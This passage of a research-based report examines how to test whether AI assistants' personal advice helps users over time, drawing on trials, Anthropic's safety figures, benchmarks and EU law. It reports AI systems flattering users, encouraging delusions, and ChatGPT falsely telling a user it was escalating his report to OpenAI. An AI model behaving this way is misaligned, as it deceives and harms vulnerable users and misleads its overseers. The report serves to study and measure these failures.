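Some chatbots built for a particular purpose seem to help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that tries to change how people think about a breakup, and reports a reduction in distress that lasted through the seven-day follow-up. Right after the session, 62% of the 94 people in the chatbot group who answered the survey reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the 109 in a control group that only filled in surveys. After a week, the figures among those who replied were 56% and 23%.

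The chatbot group was also much more willing to recommend the experience, averaging 7.9 out of 10 against the survey group's 5.8. Users apparently both approved of the chatbot and benefited from it. But a survey is a weak comparison, because people may expect a conversation about their breakup to help them more than a questionnaire would. The trial can't show whether this chatbot does more good than an ordinary assistant, a friend or a self-help page, and a week is short compared with how long people take to get over a relationship.

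Ratings might also miss a benefit. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study that compared more and less empathetic versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. People trusted the empathetic version more but didn't consistently rate it higher. They also found it slightly less helpful for relieving stress, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers combined these ratings with check-ins after each conversation and suggested that people may benefit from empathy without noticing it.

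Empathy from an assistant might keep people exercising, but this is still only a hypothesis. Eighteen people dropped out: nine after a last conversation with the version without empathy, three after one with the empathetic version, and six after one with the third version. That split could easily be chance.

### Who graded the developers' safety results?

Anthropic's December 2025 figures show why the choice of test conversations matters. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a model responded appropriately. Opus 4.1 is the older model.

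| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Longer test conversations about suicide or self-harm | 56 | 86 | 78 | Not given |
| Taking over a real conversation that had gone badly | 36 | 91 | 73 | Not given |
| Changing course in a conversation that may have been sycophantic | Not given | 10 | 16.5 | 37 |

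Even the older model looked nearly perfect on single messages, but in longer conversations it responded inappropriately 44% of the time. Opus 4.5 reduced that to 14%. Publishing only the single-message results would have hidden the problem and most of the improvement.

Anthropic wrote the single messages itself. The real conversations in the lower two rows were with older Claude models, and users had shared them through a feedback button. The newer model had to continue as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes it harder to change direction. These are useful stress tests, but they don't estimate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. Anthropic ran the suicide and self-harm tests without the standing instructions that Claude normally gets on its website.

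The last row is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations, not only ones in which Claude had behaved badly, so some may have contained little to correct. The company acknowledges significant room for improvement and attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Judging how much pushback is excessive requires deciding how far to trust people's immediate reactions, which was also the difficulty with GPT-4o.

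Anthropic's main test of sycophancy uses one Claude model to play a user over dozens of exchanges and another to grade the transcript, with staff checking some of the grades. The three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. These scores are relative, so they don't show what share of conversations contained either problem. Using models as graders allows many conversations to be tested, but a grader could miss the same problems as the model it grades. Anthropic released a version of the testing tool, called Petri, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

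OpenAI relied more on clinicians. In an August 2025 post, it said that over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries had helped write criteria for judging long conversations, but it gave no scores. Physicians can judge whether a reply follows good practice, but neither company reported whether the people in distress got help, felt better or came to harm. Like YouTube's counts of borderline recommendations, these results measure what the system produced rather than how it affected users. They are still useful, particularly when a bad reply could be dangerous.

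### How far does the comparison with feeds hold?

The comparison between feeds and AI assistants is strongest where what users approve of differs from what benefits them. A feed can rank a quarrel highly because people will comment on it, and an assistant can learn to flatter users because they give flattering answers a thumbs-up. A launch test that measures these same reactions will tend to make the mistake look like an improvement.

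In the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, people keep scrolling when they would rather stop, but someone who prefers flattering advice may have no such conflict. They can think it over calmly and still prefer it, because they don't know what a candid adviser would have told them. Time limits or a chance to reflect won't help them much unless they also get that missing information.

Assistants have an advantage over recommenders because users usually say what they want. A recommender has to infer from behaviour why someone opened TikTok, whereas a person who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet has stated a goal. The request can still conflict with the user's considered interests, as with the angry email, or when a student who needs to learn to write an essay asks for a finished one. But the developer can at least compare the result with the stated goal.

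Anyone can check the results of many tasks. If a user finds an error in a spreadsheet a week later, flattery won't easily restore their confidence in the assistant. Users' approval therefore more plausibly reflects benefit to them in programming or bookkeeping than in personal advice. If 90% of an assistant's conversations are practical tasks that it does well, its average satisfaction score may stay high while its advice about relationships gets worse.

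Outsiders can test a model's general behaviour more easily than a feed's. Cheng and colleagues put the same questions to 11 models, while auditors of TikTok had to run accounts for hours to build up a history. Finding out what real users experience is much harder, because conversations are private and can depend on what the assistant remembers about the person. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, and a test that starts with a blank account would miss that effect.

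Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that he had made world-changing discoveries. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI. Adler could discover this only because Brooks let him use the transcripts. One case can't show how common such episodes are, and nobody outside OpenAI can work that out without access to many more conversations.

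AI assistants can also have a different business model from platforms that sell adverts. Those platforms earn more when people stay longer, but a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and long conversations cost the developer more in computing. Subscriptions therefore remove much of the reason to prolong a session. OpenAI goes further and argues that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul". This argument is convincing for work that subscribers can check, but much less so for personal advice, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were keener to return to the model that had made them less willing to apologise.

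## How could a claim that an AI assistant serves its users be tested?

Renewed subscriptions and high ratings are weak evidence that an AI assistant's personal advice helped anyone, so a developer that claims it did needs a separate test. The developer already has most of the means to run one, since it can assign users at random and survey them. Suppose it announces a new model whose personal advice "serves people in the long run". Each step below for testing that claim avoids a mistake that a social media platform made with a similar one.

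### A test in seven steps

1. Restate the claim so that it could prove false. Facebook promised "more meaningful social interactions" and then scored them by counting comments and reactions, so a rise in quarrels could pass for success. The developer could write instead: "Three weeks after asking for personal advice, more users of the new model than of the old one will say that the advice served them well."

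2. Name the main outcome and the smallest change in it that would matter. Instagram's survey on hidden like counts was too small to detect a mood benefit the size of the one from leaving Facebook, so its null result settled little. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, planned a five-day trial of personalised assistants at Google DeepMind around a smallest effect of interest, 0.30 standard deviations. That is the right practice, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users can look for much smaller effects.

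3. Keep a random group on the previous model. Facebook's surveys in 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but with no comparison group, nobody could say how much of this was due to the new ranking.

4. Follow both groups for months. The Chinese sleep reminders looked harmless as an idea, and much of the extra late-night use outlasted the campaign. Assistants can have the opposite pattern, a benefit that fades. In the month-long trial that Kirk and colleagues ran, relationship-seeking chatbots put people in a better mood than relationship-avoiding ones, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions.

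5. Publish adoption rates with their denominators. Instagram reported that 90% of teenagers who set a break reminder kept it, but not that fewer than 2% used one. The same problem could arise with a proposal by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, that developers offer an optional mode designed and evaluated for long-term well-being. If 1% of users turned it on and 95% of those were pleased with it, more than 99% of all users would have gained nothing from it.

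6. Register the analysis beforehand. A firm that measures dozens of outcomes can usually find one that improved. Registration doesn't forbid changes, but it makes them visible. The team behind *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* had registered a comparison of surveys from the start and end of the trial, then switched to a method that used every survey. They listed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results.

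7. Give someone outside the firm the right to publish. Meta's Project Mercury pilot became public only through a lawsuit, whereas the academics on its 2020 election project had the final say over their papers. Those academics still relied on Meta to tell them when it altered the normal feed, so the agreement should also oblige the developer to disclose every change to either model during the test.

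### Measures suited to assistants

The claim above depends on delayed endorsement, which is the user's judgement of advice after enough time to see how it turned out. The user knows more by then, so this judgement is close to their considered interests. But it has weaknesses, so a good test would include other measures.

| Measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed endorsement | Ask weeks later whether the advice served the user well | The assistant may have influenced the answer |
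| Progress on a goal | Record the goal first and ask about it later | People sometimes have good reasons to change goals |
| Results of checkable tasks | See whether the code still runs or the figures were right | Most personal advice has no correct answer |
| Reliance | See whether people accept bad suggestions | Relying on a good tool is often sensible |
| Contact with other people | Ask how much there was and how satisfying it was | More contact isn't always better |

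Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect delayed judgements. It asks users to rate their conversations with an assistant about topics such as travel, shopping or homework. When an email on the same subject later appears in their Gmail account, BITE asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. In a two-week trial, users rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

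The trial had eight participants, and more than two-thirds of the conversations it captured were about homework. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly, and that change would not remain significant after correction for the number of ratings tested. Ratings that start high can also fall further than they can rise. BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed judgements in daily life, but not how much delayed and immediate judgements usually differ.

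Whether people follow an assistant's advice is a poor measure of whether it helps them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot at all was good for people, because both groups did it.

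Suppose a student wants to get better at writing essays but asks an assistant for a finished one. If the student's goal is recorded, researchers can check months later whether the student's writing has improved. Anderson and colleagues also want developers to measure regret and progress towards goals, but they explain that training rarely uses these measures because the results come late and seldom, and it is hard to tell which of many replies contributed to them. Approval, by contrast, comes after almost every reply.

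To measure reliance, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a task at the end of the five days in which an assistant suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on choosing plausible uses. Accepting impossible suggestions is a sign of over-reliance, and this measure works even if people don't notice that they rely too much.

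Contact with other people matters even for assistants that people use mainly for work. In the trial that paid people to stop using AI, 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, yet giving it up reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an assistant.

A test would need to measure how satisfied users are with the time they spend with other people, as well as the number of hours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as those who had a neutral one, but they were less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

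### Do benchmarks predict how users fare?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or conversations, and it can give a result in hours instead of months. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection on this subject, which draws 809 measures from 26 existing benchmarks. One AI model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns of conversation, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the replies. Ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for helpful conduct, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of tests for harmful conduct.

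Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 19 outside experts review some of the conversations. The AI judge's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. On the four measures where several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time. These results are useful evidence about whether the judge rates conversations as an expert would, but they don't show that users of a high-scoring model are better off. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they can't know the long-term consequences of the behaviours they measured.

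The benchmarks also depend heavily on their designers' views of a good answer. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) gives its AI judges a weighted list of questions, in which referring to principles of human flourishing has a weight of 3 and plausibly increasing the user's lasting well-being has a weight of 1. A model could therefore gain more points for mentioning those principles than for helping the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores support for users' control over their own lives, found that xAI's Grok did well on behaviours close to following instructions but had the lowest scores on the two that most require resisting the user. Its average would not show this important weakness.

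AI judges seem better at measuring narrower behaviour. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI rater and a human agreed more often than two humans did about which considerations a chatbot had raised. But even an accurate measure of sycophancy doesn't capture its effects.

No published study appears to have tested whether a better score on any of these benchmarks predicts better outcomes for users. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) notes that few studies connect what an AI agent does in each turn with how its users fare, and sets out to measure both in a randomised trial. Outcome trials are feasible. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, students at several institutions tried a purpose-built AI tool, which appeared to improve their emotional well-being.

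As a compromise, *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests using immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as early signs of long-term flourishing. That is worth testing, but the deactivation trial gives reason for caution. People who had given up AI reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the control group two weeks after the trial, but not when it ended.

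A developer could validate a benchmark by scoring, say, 30 successive updates on it and running the seven-step test on each. If updates with better scores also tended to raise delayed endorsement, the benchmark could replace some of the later tests.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer's update raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 83%. Of the people who asked the old model for personal advice, 70% endorse the advice three weeks later. The developer decides that a change of one percentage point in this endorsement rate, in either direction, would matter because it would affect 100,000 out of ten million people asking for advice.

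Immediate approval and later endorsement can move in opposite directions. In *RLHS* (2025), models trained in the standard way received higher immediate ratings, but models trained on feedback given with simulated hindsight received higher ratings later and were more useful to people.

With the usual targets for false alarms and missed effects, the sample-size formula for percentages gives:

n per group = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.01² ≈ 32,600

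The developer therefore needs about 33,000 answers from each group. If 10% of people reply, it must invite about 330,000 people per group, or 660,000 in total. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily do this. If the two groups then gave the same answers, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points, small enough to rule out a change of a full point. The developer could truthfully say that people liked the new model more, but not that its advice served them better.

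The bigger danger is that different kinds of people reply in each group. Suppose the update makes things worse and endorsement falls to 69%. Some of the disappointed users stop using the product and ignore the survey.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| True endorsement | 70% | 69% |
| Response rate among people who endorse the advice | 10% | 10% |
| Response rate among everyone else | 10% | 9% |
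| Answers endorsing the advice | 23,100 | 22,770 |
| Other answers | 9,900 | 9,207 |
| Measured endorsement | 70.0% | 71.2% |

A loss of one point now looks like a gain of 1.2 points, and with this many answers the false gain would be statistically significant. Sending more invitations would make the false gain look more certain without correcting it.

The overall response rates differ by 0.3 percentage points, 10.0% against 9.7%. Real studies often have much larger gaps. In the trial that paid people to give up AI, 86% of those who gave it up for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar results, but such adjustments rely on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

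People who leave the product are especially easy to miss. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. Only 37% answered the second survey, and about a quarter of them had stopped using chatbots. A survey inside the app would have missed that quarter.

The developer should therefore email everyone it originally assigned to a group, including people who have left, and report each group's response rate. It can also pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer. In this example, about 3,100 paid answers from the new model's non-respondents would be enough to reliably show that they were less satisfied than the people who replied. Correcting the estimate to within a point would take many more.

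Paying people from the start may be simpler. Luettgau and colleagues paid their participants and kept about 95% of them until the follow-up. At that rate, the developer would need only about 35,000 people per group, and at $5 an answer the survey would cost roughly $330,000. Volunteers for a paid study may not be typical users, but the two groups would remain comparable.

### Problems that remain

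An assistant may shape the user judgements that researchers rely on to assess it. Sharma and colleagues found Claude conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of these users continued to believe what Claude had told them. By contrast, people who sent personal messages that Claude had drafted often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Asking users later whether they endorse an interaction would therefore probably detect the regretted messages but miss the false beliefs.

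The developer could partly address this by measuring outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the advice, such as whether a debt fell or a factual belief was correct. It could also show a random half of respondents how the other model would have answered their question before asking for their opinion, so that they know what a more candid adviser might have said. This may not change many opinions. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one to the neutral and challenging ones. But those people chose immediately, before they could see the results of the advice.

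A survey about delayed endorsement raises few privacy problems, because researchers need only each person's group and answer, not the conversation. Studying why the advice failed requires more data. BITE keeps browsing records on the user's computer and asks permission each time to share those from the period between a conversation and the follow-up. This gives people control, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the main result shouldn't depend on the shared records.

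Users also want different things. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The developer could let people choose first and then randomly assign the model, so that it compares people who made the same choice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, depending on their circumstances, and that evaluators need to know something about the user to tell the difference.

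An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who cut off a relative on the assistant's advice and regret it, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Even if every additional person harmed stops endorsing the assistant, the average endorsement rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 3.3 million answers per group. Asking every respondent about this harm directly would take only about 23,500 answers per group, so the developer should list the most serious harms in advance and measure each one separately.

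A test should also plan to report results separately for vulnerable groups. In ImpactBench, models did better on average with simulated teenagers than with adults. But on three measures of good conduct around emotional dependence, their pass rate was 58.9% with teenagers and 66.7% with adults.

Finally, developers may replace a model before a study of it ends. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results 18 months later. A developer can address this by comparing methods of updating models instead of testing a single model. For example, one group of users could receive models trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while another received models trained without them. The comparison would remain useful as both models changed, but maintaining two versions is expensive. A cheaper method is to delay all updates except urgent safety fixes by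 six months for a small random group of users. This would show whether half a year of changes had helped overall, but not which changes mattered.

### What can outsiders check now?

Outsiders can already test how a model behaves, for example with Anthropic's Petri tool. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they used to classify conversations, so other developers could run the same analysis on their own data. Users can also donate their records, as 326 people in the deactivation trial did when they shared data on their ChatGPT use for the follow-up. Participants who had given up AI said they were still using it less two weeks later, but the records showed no statistically significant difference, so researchers shouldn't rely on self-reports alone.

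Neither public tools nor donated records show which version a developer randomly gave each user, or what the developer's internal surveys found. European law may soon help researchers get such information. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. From January 2027, OpenAI will have the duties that the largest social media platforms already have. Approved researchers will then be able to request internal data on risks, including risks to mental well-being. Other researchers will be entitled only to publicly accessible data, which doesn't include private conversations.

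It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. The designation is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* ("New EU regulation for ChatGPT raises questions"), finds the designation defensible but says its consequences depend on how the Commission applies it. The law has no separate category for AI assistants, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, so an assistant without a large search function might escape these duties.

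Even full access would give researchers only the data that OpenAI has collected. The access rules described by Vermeulen and Lemoine don't require the company to keep a random group of users on an older model or to ask users, weeks later, whether the assistant's advice served them well.
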